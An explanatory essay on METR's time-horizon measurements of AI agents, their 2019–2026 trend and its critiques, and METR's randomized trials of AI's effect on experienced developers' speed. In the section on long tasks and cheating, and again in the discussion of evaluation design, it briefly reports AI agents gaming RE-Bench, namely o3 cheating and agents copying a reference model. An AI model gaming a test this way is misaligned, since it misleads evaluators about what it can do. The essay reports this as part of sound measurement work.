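The original suite had 170 tasks. Sixty-six are short tasks that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. The seven RE-Bench tasks count as eight hours each. Most of the rest come from HCAST, METR's collection of software tasks lasting from a minute to 30 hours. In one HCAST task, a person spends about nine minutes fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. In another, a person spends about eight hours writing GPU code so that a tool for testing financial trades runs 30 times faster.

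METR had people attempt the tasks more than 800 times, for a total of 2,529 hours. Most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities, and on average they had about five years of relevant experience. METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. For 21 tasks, METR had no timings and relied on its researchers' estimates.

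An agent then attempts each task several times (eight in the original study, six in METR's later evaluations), and each attempt counts as a pass or a fail. For tasks with a continuous score, METR sets a pass mark at roughly human level. For RE-Bench, the pass mark is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

Finally, METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task:

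$$p = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a person needs, $h$ is the agent's 50% time horizon, and $\beta$ controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When $t = h$, the logarithms cancel and the chance of success is $\sigma(0)$, or one half. Similar tasks get less weight, so that twenty variations on one problem don't dominate the result.

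Suppose an agent attempts many tasks of four different lengths, with these results:

| Time a person needs | Runs the agent passes | Prediction of the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 85% | 85% |
| 1 hour | 65% | 64% |
| 4 hours | 35% | 36% |
| 16 hours | 15% | 15% |

The best fit has $h$ = 2 hours and $\beta$ = 0.84. To find the 80% horizon, one sets $p$ to 0.8 and solves for $t$:

$$t_{80} = h\,e^{-\ln(0.8/0.2)/\beta} = 2 \text{ hours} \times e^{-1.39/0.84} \approx 23 \text{ minutes}$$

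That is about a fifth of the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found a similar gap in real models, whose 80% horizons were a sixth to a quarter as long as their 50% horizons.

METR finds the trend by plotting the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fitting a straight line through the points. The slope gives the doubling time. METR estimates the uncertainty by randomly resampling the task families, tasks and runs 10,000 times and measuring how much the result changes.

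### What a two-hour horizon does not mean

The two hours describe the difficulty of the task, not how long an agent can work by itself. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they can do, partly because they often write the code in one go and look up less.

An agent with a two-hour horizon passes two-hour tasks about half the time on average, but its success rate varies from task to task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on the original suite. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always passed about a third, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Restarting the agent after a failure, which helped a lot on RE-Bench in 2024, would therefore turn only some of its failures into passes.

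METR advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that a newcomer to the work, such as a new hire or freelancer, could finish in two hours. Someone who already knows the project may need much less time. Kwa and colleagues tested this on a small set of real repairs to METR's own code and found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. The agents' results fitted the contractors' times. At that ratio, a two-hour horizon corresponds to between 7 and 24 minutes of a maintainer's work.

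A long task also has to be one coherent piece of work. Solving 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems is a one-hour task done 1,000 times, since 1,000 people could each solve one. METR has in mind something like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what has already failed.

METR's time horizon does not apply to all intellectual work, since the tasks behind it come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The research group Epoch AI gave the example of OSWorld, a test of simple computer use whose median task takes a person about 112 seconds. People scored about 73%, while the best systems of the time scored a little over 40%. Yet AI could already find facts in texts that would take most people days to read. METR found that horizons in other fields grew similarly but had very different lengths,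 and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

Even within software, a 50% success rate is poor for work that nobody checks. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could ruin the estimate. The estimate also depends heavily on the assumed curve. If the curve in the worked example continued to 99%, the horizon would be about half a minute. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposes a different model, in which an agent runs the same risk of failure for each minute the task would take a person. Its success rate then halves with every two hours of task length. That gives an 80% horizon of 39 minutes and a 99% horizon of just under two minutes, which is more than three times the other estimate but still far below the 50% horizon of two hours.

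### The record from 2019 to late 2026

The 50% horizon rose from about two seconds for GPT-2 to about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the leading models doubled about every seven months over this period (207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days). The 80% horizon doubled at almost the same rate.

Some of the gain came from recovering better from mistakes. In 12 of the 31 failed GPT-4 runs that the researchers read, the model kept repeating an action that didn't work. o1, a later model, did this in only 2 of 32 failed runs, though it gave up too early in 16. Its failures were also on harder tasks, because it could already do the easier ones.

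o3 was well above the long-run line, an early sign that growth might have sped up. By August 2025, Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 135 days for that year, against 185 days in 2024. He had seen reasonable arguments for much faster progress, perhaps an eight-hour horizon by then, on the grounds that companies were greatly expanding reinforcement learning. GPT-5 came out that month and fell well short.

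In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which raised the number of tasks to 228 and the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Using the new suite, METR estimated that time horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023, or every 89 days counting only models released since 2024.

The suite soon became too easy again. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra's January forecast already looked too low. But in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) cautioned against taking the 12 hours literally, because long tasks were scarce and many of their human completion times were guesses. There were 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time.

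When a model fails so few tasks, there is little data to locate the point where its success rate falls to one half. Leaving out a handful of the hardest tasks can move the estimate by days, and the upper end of the interval is much less certain than the lower end. In May 2026, METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview with a time horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR (2026) had already written in its February progress report that it needed much longer tasks, because most of the tasks used for the original measurements had taken its contractors eight hours or less.

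Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) introduced the longer tasks on November 20, 2026, in an update titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The full title adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months.

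| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
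| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours | beyond the suite's range |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | about a working week | from the new suite |

The figures down to Opus 4.5 are the ones METR published in January. In March it corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its measurements, so the earlier figures aren't perfectly comparable with the later ones.

Small differences in doubling time make a large difference over a year:

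| Measurement | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 study, models since 2019 | 207 days | 3.4 times |
| Time Horizon 1.1, models since 2023 | 131 days | 7 times |
| Time Horizon 1.1, models since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |
| November 2026 update | 3.6 months | 10 times |

Growth since 2023 has clearly been faster than the old trend of doubling every seven months, but it is much less clear whether growth is still accelerating. The November estimate of the doubling time is longer than the January estimate of 89 days, which was based on fewer than a dozen models.

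### Thirteen months at three speeds

Suppose the horizon was five hours in late November 2025, when Anthropic released Opus 4.5. Thirteen months later, at the end of 2026, it would be

$$5 \text{ hours} \times 2^{13/d}$$

where $d$ is the doubling time in months. A seven-month doubling gives about 18 hours, a 4.3-month doubling about 41 hours, and a 3.6-month doubling about 61 hours.

If GPT-6 Astra's working week means a 50% horizon of about 40 hours, horizons are already growing much faster than the old trend. Going from 5 hours to 40 takes three doublings, which happened in less than a year, so they averaged less than four months each. The two measurements come from different sets of tasks, so the comparison is imperfect. But the new tasks would have to overstate the horizon by a factor of more than two for growth to match the old trend of doubling every seven months.

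Uncertainty about the starting point affects the projections at least as much as the choice of trend. The top of the interval for Opus 4.5's time horizon is more than four times the bottom, while the fastest of the three projections is 3.4 times the slowest. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, that interval gives a range of about 35 to 150 hours by the end of 2026.

METR has more confidence in the trend than in any one model's horizon. If the suite contains eight-hour tasks that are unusually easy for AI, every model's horizon will be too long by a similar factor. On a logarithmic scale, that error raises the whole line without changing its slope.

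### Tidy tasks and newcomers' times

The tasks are tidier than most real work, and Transformer's *Against the METR graph* calls them contrived and unrealistic. METR has said much the same since the beginning. To find out how much this matters, Kwa and colleagues rated the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the agent works or whether resources run out. Agents did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on messier and tidier tasks.

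That is stronger evidence for the doubling time than for the horizon itself. METR scored even its messiest tasks automatically, and when it had people judge the agents' work as a whole, performance dropped substantially. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues from OpenAI's and Google's own data that horizons on real research work are far shorter.

*Against the METR graph* also objects that METR took its human times from a very small and biased sample of its peers. METR conceded part of this in a January 2026 note on limitations. It expected top engineers, such as those at AI companies, to be faster than the people it timed, and estimated that different conventions for timing people could change horizons by a factor of more than 1.25. It considered consistency more important than the choice of convention. It also left failed attempts out of the averages because people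 often failed for irrelevant reasons.

A more worrying problem is that, in Time Horizon 1.1, METR had human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more. It relied on estimates for the other 26, and these tasks mattered most for measuring the newest models.

A reanalysis from late November 2026, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), treated the time each task takes humans as uncertain instead of exact. Counting failed attempts raised horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower horizons by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

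The reanalysis couldn't check whether METR gave the hardest tasks to its best people. If METR did, the recorded times for those tasks are too short compared with the times for easy ones. METR would then underestimate the time horizons of models that can complete the hard tasks, and true growth would be faster than it reports. If the strongest people mostly did the easy tasks, true growth would be slower than METR reports, but this seems less likely.

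### Few long tasks, cheating and a changing mix

A small number of tasks can decide a model's result. *How to game the METR plot* found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 0% success rate on tasks of two to four hours was based on only about six tasks, mostly cybersecurity contests. Since METR had published descriptions of the tasks, a company could raise its model's score by training it on such contests. The model would then seem better at long tasks in general when it had only improved at those contests. METR's intervals account for a lucky or unlucky choice of tasks, but not for a company training its model for the test.

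A model can also get an undeserved score by cheating, as o3 did on RE-Bench. METR checks for cheating automatically and by hand, and several people review suspicious runs before it publishes a result. In Time Horizon 1.1, it also removed or repaired tasks that were easy to exploit. Undetected cheating on a thirty-hour task could noticeably lengthen a model's measured horizon because so few tasks are that long, while on a two-minute task it would hardly matter.

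Changing the task suite also changes the estimates for older models. When METR moved to Time Horizon 1.1, its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. These changes made the trend steeper, shortening the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131 without any new model. METR acknowledged that the trend is "somewhat sensitive to task composition". It thought the new tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty, but considered the new suite an improvement overall. The new doubling time was still within the old estimate's interval. The November 2026 figure comes from yet another set of tasks, so some of the difference between 4.3 months and 3.6 months may reflect the tasks instead of the models.

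In an independent check from 2025, Kwa and colleagues found that the time horizon doubled about every 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems from public projects. That is half the 143 days that METR's own suite showed for models of 2024. They suspected that the estimates of human times exaggerated the growth, because they assumed an engineer who had already spent a few hours with the code. This would save the most time on easy problems, making them look too short and the horizon seem to grow too fast. METR's similar trends in other fields are open to the same doubt. The critic replied in a comment on Transformer that many of these also depend on guesses about human times and on unrealistic tasks.

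### Whether hours are the right unit

METR's curve is based on the assumption that difficulty for AI rises as much when task length goes from 3 to 30 minutes as when it goes from 30 minutes to 5 hours, since both steps multiply the length by ten. Fithian (2026) dropped this assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and estimated the difficulty of each length from the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, then rose steadily.

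A model that could do three-minute tasks therefore needed only slightly more ability to do half-hour ones. The leading models crossed this range between GPT-4 in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, so part of the growth in those years required little added ability. Each doubling since then has required more. If horizons have kept doubling at least as fast, as METR's figures suggest, the underlying ability has improved faster than the straight line implies. METR (2026) had considered changes of this sort in a March note on its statistical model. It was unsure of their effect but thought they were unlikely to move its estimates outside the published intervals.

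*The “Length” of “Horizons”* objects more broadly that digging a canal across Mexico by hand, discovering the laws of electromagnetism and talking a head of state out of a war are all difficult, but may not be difficult in ways that can be compared in hours. The essay allows that the measure may still track progress on particular kinds of work. In a July 2026 note on other possible measures, METR (2026) similarly explained that a time horizon would predict how an agent does on an untested task only if it were stable across tasks, and METR's own results in other fields show that it isn't. The note also suggests money as a more natural unit for comparing what agents and people spend on a problem. An agent that costs a few dollars to run and one that costs thousands can have the same time horizon.

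### How the trend compares with the 2022 dates

In March 2025 Kwa and colleagues projected that AI would reach a time horizon of one working month (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Getting there from 40 hours in November 2026 would take about two more doublings. If the horizon doubled every 3.6 months, it would reach a month by July 2027, and even at the old rate of one doubling every seven months, it would do so by early 2028. It would reach a working year (2,000 hours) in mid-2028 at the faster rate and in early 2030 at the slower one.

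Cotra set the story of Magma and Alex in the late 2020s. On this measure, agents are on course to handle engineering projects of the size the story requires by about then. If the true value is 20 hours, not 40, each date comes later by one doubling time, which is seven months at most.

The difference between newcomers and experienced staff matters more. If agents' horizons are 18 times shorter when measured by a maintainer's time, the worst ratio METR found, agents need another 4.2 doublings to make up the difference. That would delay a horizon of one working year to late 2029 at the fast rate and to 2032 at the slow one, still well before Cotra's median of 2040. Her median would be about right only if the trend slows sharply or research depends on something other than the length of well-specified tasks.

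The trend could well slow, because companies have been putting a growing share of their computing power into reinforcement learning, and that share can't keep growing as fast once it is large. But there are good reasons to think research depends on other things.

If a project has five week-long tasks, each depending on the success of the one before, an agent that succeeds half the time at each task would complete all five about 3% of the time, assuming the chances are independent. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time would complete all five about a third of the time. A person who notices each failure and restarts the work can raise these rates a lot, but then the research still needs that person. Time horizons measure only whether the agent finished the task, not how hard it would be for someone else to notice a failure.

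Mistakes are easiest to notice where a program can check the answer, which is also where reinforcement learning has helped most. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the November update also included tasks that call for judgement, and that models were weaker at them. An experienced scientist may take ten minutes to choose between two research directions, so METR would count the choice as a very short task. But METR might not be able to score it, because it may have no clear result for a year.

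Longer time horizons also don't shorten the wait for computing power, which Cotra's reader raised as an objection in 2022. A three-week training run takes just as long when an agent starts it as when a person does.

Models that can finish a week's worth of test tasks still have trouble with ordinary office work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI, whose staff research AI. None met Epoch's standard for its employees, not even the two that rank highest on Epoch's general index of AI ability.

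## The 2025 trial in which AI tools slowed experienced developers

RE-Bench and the time horizon measure what an agent can finish on its own. In early 2025, most programmers instead used AI to help with their own work, and METR ran a randomized trial to measure how this affected their speed. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) reports that experienced developers took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI, although they believed it had cut their time by 20%.

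### How the trial worked

Earlier experiments had mostly found that AI helped. In one, it made programmers 56% faster at building a basic web server, but models have probably seen many versions of that exercise in training. Other researchers studied real work and counted lines of code or pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code). AI can raise both counts without more work getting done, because it may write longer code for the same purpose or lead people to split one change into several. METR wanted real tasks that the developers had defined in advance.

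METR recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects, which publish their code and accept changes from outsiders. The projects included two machine-learning libraries, scikit-learn and Hugging Face Transformers, and GHC, a compiler for the programming language Haskell. The average project was about ten years old and had 1.1 million lines of code. On average, the developers had worked on their projects for five years and made 1,500 changes. METR paid them $150 an hour.

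Each developer listed real jobs that the project needed, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and split up big ones into tasks of about two hours or less. For each task, the developer estimated how long it would take with AI and without it. Only then did a simulated coin flip decide whether the developer could use AI. (METR had assigned 25 early tasks by a different random method, and leaving them out made the slowdown 20%.)

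When AI was allowed on a task, developers could use any AI tool they liked, or none. On the other tasks, they could use a search engine but no generative AI. They usually recorded their screens, submitted the finished work for the project's normal review, and reported how long they spent, including time on changes reviewers asked for. They completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without.

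Most of the developers used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in chatbot and an agent that can search and edit files and run commands. The models were mainly Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, among the best available at the time. Almost all the developers had used chatbots such as ChatGPT before, but only 44% had used Cursor. METR trained each developer in a half-hour call and sent tips when the recordings showed easy ways to improve.

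### The result in minutes

METR estimated the effect of AI with the equation

$$\log T = \alpha + \beta A + \delta \log F + \varepsilon$$

where $T$ is the time a task took, $A$ is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 if not, and $F$ is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, which stands in for difficulty. The last term, $\varepsilon$, is random variation. AI changes the time by $e^{\beta} - 1$. The estimate of $\beta$ was about 0.17, which gives 19%, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%.

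Including the forecast makes a large difference to the result. In the raw averages, tasks with AI took 34% longer, but by chance they were also somewhat harder. Developers had forecast that these tasks would take 116 minutes without AI, compared with 106 minutes for the other group of tasks.

Over all 246 tasks, the developers' forecasts averaged about 112 minutes without AI and 85 minutes with it. Suppose a task really does take 112 minutes without AI. The forecasts, the developers' later beliefs and the measured effect then give these times for the same task with AI:

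| Source of the estimate | Change in time | Time with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | −39% | 68 minutes |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | −38% | 69 minutes |
| Developers' forecast before each task | −24% | 85 minutes |
| Developers' belief after the trial | −20% | 90 minutes |
| Measured in the trial | +19% | 133 minutes (114 to 156) |

The developers had reported their own times, so they could have known that such a task took 133 minutes. They misjudged how long it would have taken without AI. Someone who spends 133 minutes on a task and thinks AI saved 20% must believe it would otherwise have taken about 167 minutes, when the real figure is 112.

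The developers were much better at comparing tasks with one another. Their forecasts of how long each task would take correlated fairly well with the actual times (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without). On the tasks where they expected AI to help most, it didn't slow them down. They evidently had some idea of where AI was more useful, but were wrong about whether it saved time overall.

### The explanations METR tested

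METR labelled what the developers were doing in 84 hours of usable screen recordings. With AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information. Instead they wrote prompts, waited for answers and checked the output. They were also idle somewhat more of the time. Checking and cleaning up AI output took about 9% of their time, and waiting for it took about 4%.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five, including over-optimism about AI. The developers were free to stop using AI, so the slowdown could last only if they didn't notice it.

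Another factor was how well the developers knew the code. AI slowed them down more on familiar kinds of task, and less where they would have needed to look things up. One developer, new to a feature of the version-control system Git, thought the job would have taken three more hours without AI. The size and complexity of the projects also seemed to matter, since developers complained that the AI edited unrelated parts of large files.

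Unreliable output wasted time too. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and 56% of them said they often had to make major changes to AI code. Finally, much of what they knew about their projects wasn't written down, so the model had no access to it. For example, a developer might remember that one odd line keeps an old version of the software working.

For the other 16 explanations, METR found either unclear evidence or evidence against. Most of them are in this table:

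| Possible explanation | What METR found | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Developers overused AI because they were in a trial | Some said so, but normal users slowed down by a similar amount | Unclear |
| The tasks were untypical | They were real work, but smaller than usual | Unclear |
| Developers did more on each task with AI | They wrote 47% more code for the expected hours, which could be chance; those who reported doing more slowed down less | Unclear |
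| Developers did the tasks in a biased order | Nobody reported this, but they could choose the order | Unclear |
| Developers gave up speed for ease | Some found the work less tiring, and 69% kept using Cursor afterwards | Unclear |
| First drafts were worse with AI | Fixes after review took 15 minutes with AI and 9 without, possibly by chance | Unclear |
| AI was slow to answer | Opinions differed about whether the wait mattered | Unclear |
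| Cursor didn't get the best out of the models | It used little computation per answer | Unclear |
| Cursor was an unfamiliar editor | Those who used a similar editor for both kinds of task slowed down by 24% | Unlikely |
| Developers broke the rules or ignored AI | They used AI in 3 of 54 recordings where it was forbidden, and in about 84% of those where it was allowed | Unlikely |
| Developers dropped the harder tasks without AI | Those who dropped none slowed down by 21% | Unlikely |
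| Developers misreported their times | Timing the recordings gave 25%, against 24% from reports on the same tasks | Unlikely |

These comparisons divide 246 tasks into small groups, and METR warned against relying on any single comparison. The slowdown barely changed when METR timed or analysed the tasks differently, so the evidence against measurement error is stronger than the evidence for any particular cause.

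### Objections to the trial

Sixteen developers is a small sample. Three quarters of them were slower with AI, and the bottom of the interval is just above zero. When METR also accounted for chance in which developers joined, the interval widened somewhat. The slowdown could therefore be much smaller than 19%, and a similar group might show none.

The gap between what developers believed and what the trial measured is more certain than the slowdown itself, because even the bottom of the interval is far from a 20% saving. In an August 2025 note on how it had presented the trial, METR (2025) said it had considered leading with the gap for this reason. It also expected the gap to carry over to more settings than the slowdown would. It led with the slowdown anyway, partly because that finding was in some tension with its own work on time horizons and it didn't want to play down an awkward result.

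The programmer and blogger Willison (2025) suspected that AI tools take much longer to learn than people expect, and that the developers in the trial were slower because they were still learning. Nate Rush, one of the trial's lead authors, replied that earlier studies had found time savings among people with no more experience with AI tools. The outside experts who forecast a large saving had also known how little the developers had used Cursor. He added that very experienced users might have become worse at programming without AI, which would make AI look more helpful than it was. But he accepted that some skills might take hundreds of hours to acquire, and that the trial couldn't measure their effect.

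The trial's data provide little evidence that developers were slower because they lacked practice with the tools. Developers didn't improve noticeably over their first 50 hours with Cursor. Willison pointed to the one developer then known to have more than 50 hours of experience with it, who was about 25% faster with AI. After publication, a second developer told METR that he had misreported his experience and had used Cursor for over 100 hours. He had been slower with AI, and including him reduces the experienced users' average time saving to about zero.

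Some critics thought the projects were unusual, and METR agreed. It wrote that the findings were consistent with AI tools saving a lot of time on small new projects or unfamiliar code. It also thought better models might speed up the same developers on the same projects.

METR paid the developers by the hour, which gave them no reason to hurry. It chose hourly pay because a bonus for each finished task might have led them to split up their work or lower their standards. The rate was the same with and without AI, so hourly pay would explain the slowdown only if it made developers dawdle more when they had AI.

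Two differences help reconcile the result with the benchmarks. In a small study in August 2025, METR (2025) had agents attempt 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. Their code often worked, but a maintainer couldn't use it as it was because of missing tests, poor formatting or low quality. Automatic scoring would count much of that work as a success, while a developer in the trial would have had to fix it. The developers in the trial were also much quicker on their own projects than the newcomers whose times METR uses for time horizons, so AI had less time to save.

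### The follow-up and the developers who would not work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. It had 57 developers, of whom 10 had taken part in the first trial. Together they worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 projects, some of them smaller and newer than before. Each task again had a random assignment, but METR cut the pay to $50 an hour. METR (2026) published these estimates in February:

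| Group | Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Follow-up, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Follow-up, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the new intervals include zero, so neither result alone shows that AI saved time. The change between the trials is somewhat clearer. If the first two rows were independent, the difference between them would be a little over twice its standard error, so chance would be an unlikely explanation. But the ten developers who returned may not have been typical of the original sixteen.

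METR also considered the estimates unreliable because more developers now refused to take part. They didn't want to do half their work without AI, so the trial was missing the people who expected the most from AI. Of those who did join, between 30% and 50% said they hadn't submitted some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. One avoided submitting anything that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Another compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber.

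Suppose, for example, that a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours by hand, and AI cuts the time by 10% for seven of them and by 90% for the other three. With AI, all ten take 13.2 hours instead of 20, a saving of 34%. If the developer submits only the seven, the trial will measure a saving of 10%.

The same preference affected tasks after the coin flip. Some developers were less likely to finish the tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Others ran several agents at once or worked on something else while an agent ran, so they found it hard to say how long each task had taken. The lower pay probably put people off too, though METR thought higher expectations of AI were the main cause.

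METR concluded that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, and that its estimates were likely too low, though it could not determine by how much. This kind of trial works less well as AI becomes more useful, because it depends on people being willing to work without AI. METR has considered shorter trials with higher pay, and trials that give everyone the same fixed tasks.

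### More code, but fewer finished products

Two field studies from 2026 avoid this problem by observing people at work, but they lack random assignment. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had ordered a doubling of pull requests in June 2025. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21 to 44 by April 2026. After allowing for changes that affected the whole company, the researchers estimated that AI was associated with about a 1.46-fold increase. The pull requests also became larger, so developers weren't just splitting the same work into more of them.

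The extra code doubled the load on each reviewer, and the share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while automated review expanded. The share of changes that developers later undid didn't rise, but this wouldn't reveal problems that nobody had noticed yet.

Two of the study's findings bear on the objections to METR's trial. Output rose by 44% in code repositories created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, a gain too small to distinguish from zero. That fits METR's finding that AI is poorly suited to large, mature projects. Output also rose by only about 12% when a developer began using AI, and continued to rise over the following months. The learning curve Willison described would produce this pattern, but the models were also improving. He and colleagues tested for the effect of new models, but an invented release date in a month without a launch seemed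 to matter as much as the real ones, so they couldn't separate the effect of practice from that of better tools.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, looked at what happens to the additional code. They studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub and compared those who adopted AI tools with similar users a year earlier. With all the tools together, commits (recorded changes to code) rose by 180%, the number of projects that developers worked on by 50%, and software releases by 30%. More new apps appeared in most of the large app marketplaces, but total use of new apps didn't rise.

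Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to steps that people still do, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort is 0.25, which means that one is a poor substitute for the other. METR's formula for a researcher's uplift contains a similar quantity, $\sigma$. If $\sigma$ is 0.25 and researchers spent half their time coding before AI, the uplift could not exceed about 2.5, even if coding became instantaneous. Research may have different bottlenecks from commercial software, so this limit is only illustrative. It could rise if AI takes over the later steps. Interviewed by Eastwood for *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, Demirer expected AI to help with some of them, such as approvals and meeting summaries.

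### What the trial means for the 2022 dates

Cotra didn't forecast how much time AI would save programmers in 2025, so a slowdown doesn't contradict her dates. It is harder to reconcile with her remark that coding models were already helping researchers a little in 2022. If the best tools of early 2025 slowed down experts working on their own code, any help three years earlier was probably limited to easier or less familiar work.

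The follow-up also measured a far smaller effect than her scenario requires. An 18% saving makes coding about 1.22 times as fast. For a researcher who used to spend half their time coding, METR's formula with $\sigma$ close to 1 gives an uplift of about 1.10. Cotra thinks doubling the pace of AI progress would take roughly ten times as much research labour. Speeding up coding alone would have fallen well short of that, even if the follow-up missed most of the true saving.

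But maintaining open-source software differs from AI research, even when the software is a machine-learning library. Researchers often write short new programs to try out an idea, and AI seems to help more with those than with mature projects. AI companies also have large codebases that rely on undocumented knowledge, where the difficulties developers had in the trial would be more likely to recur. The trial therefore gives little idea of how much the same tools were speeding up research at these companies.

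The trial is even less informative about AI that works alone. The developers spent much of their time with AI prompting it and checking its output, and nobody would do this for each task in Cotra's scenario once Alex was running the research. A modest improvement in an agent's success rate could make it reliable enough to work unchecked, so that it saves people nearly all of their time instead of slowing them down. The tools have also changed a great deal since the trial. The 19% slowdown comes from a few experts using the models of early 2025, so it is poor evidence about the pace of research in late 2026.

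The finding that developers misjudged their own speed has held up better. They believed tasks took 0.80 times as long with AI, when they actually took 1.19 times as long, so they overstated the speed-up by a factor of about 1.5. If the engineers who told Steinhardt that AI made them three times as fast were wrong by the same factor, they were about twice as fast. Nobody knows whether the factor is the same for newer tools or larger gains, and people may find it easier to recognize a threefold speed-up than a small slowdown.

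METR still uses surveys because they are cheap and can address questions that other methods can't. In its May 2026 survey, METR (2026) asked separately about speed and the value of the work, but acknowledged that people struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately. The same doubt applies to AI companies' surveys of their own staff.

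## Research work without quick feedback: judgement tests and company data

Magma wanted Alex to do everything a scientist does at a desk, including work that no program can score. Such work includes research judgement, which means choosing what to study, deciding which results to trust and working out what to do next. It may take months to notice a poor choice, and even then it can be hard to tell from bad luck. Ways to test AI on such work include having experts grade its answers and looking at how it performs in real research.

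### Designing evaluations and grading arguments

METR's November 2026 update, in which Kinniment and colleagues introduced week-long software tasks, also tested two kinds of judgement, with people doing the grading. In one test, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored the designs, according to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article.

Designing an evaluation is a good test of judgement because a flawed evaluation can still run without errors. On RE-Bench, for example, agents did well on some tasks by copying a reference model or making lucky guesses. A designer has to foresee such problems and pick an ability worth measuring, and a model has no quick way to check that it has done either, though it can check that its code works.

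METR's employees considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Yet METR rated newer models such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These findings are compatible if "borderline" means that a design had some merit but METR's staff still wouldn't have used it. On that reading, the best models improved within a year, but a count of useful designs would not have shown it.

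A score of zero is less bad if few first proposals from people would pass the same review. METR's experience with RE-Bench suggests that even specialists often get evaluations wrong.

In the other test, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. Such arguments have no answer key, but a careful reader can tell a strong one from a weak one. The result also matters for training, because a company that wanted to teach models judgement without paying experts to grade every attempt would need a model that grades as well as the experts do.

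Neither test gives a rate of progress comparable to a doubling time. The ratings "clearly below" and "borderline above" have no unit, so nobody can calculate from them when models will be comfortably above the bar. Matt Putz, who worked on the update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and wasn't surprised that models did poorly on them.

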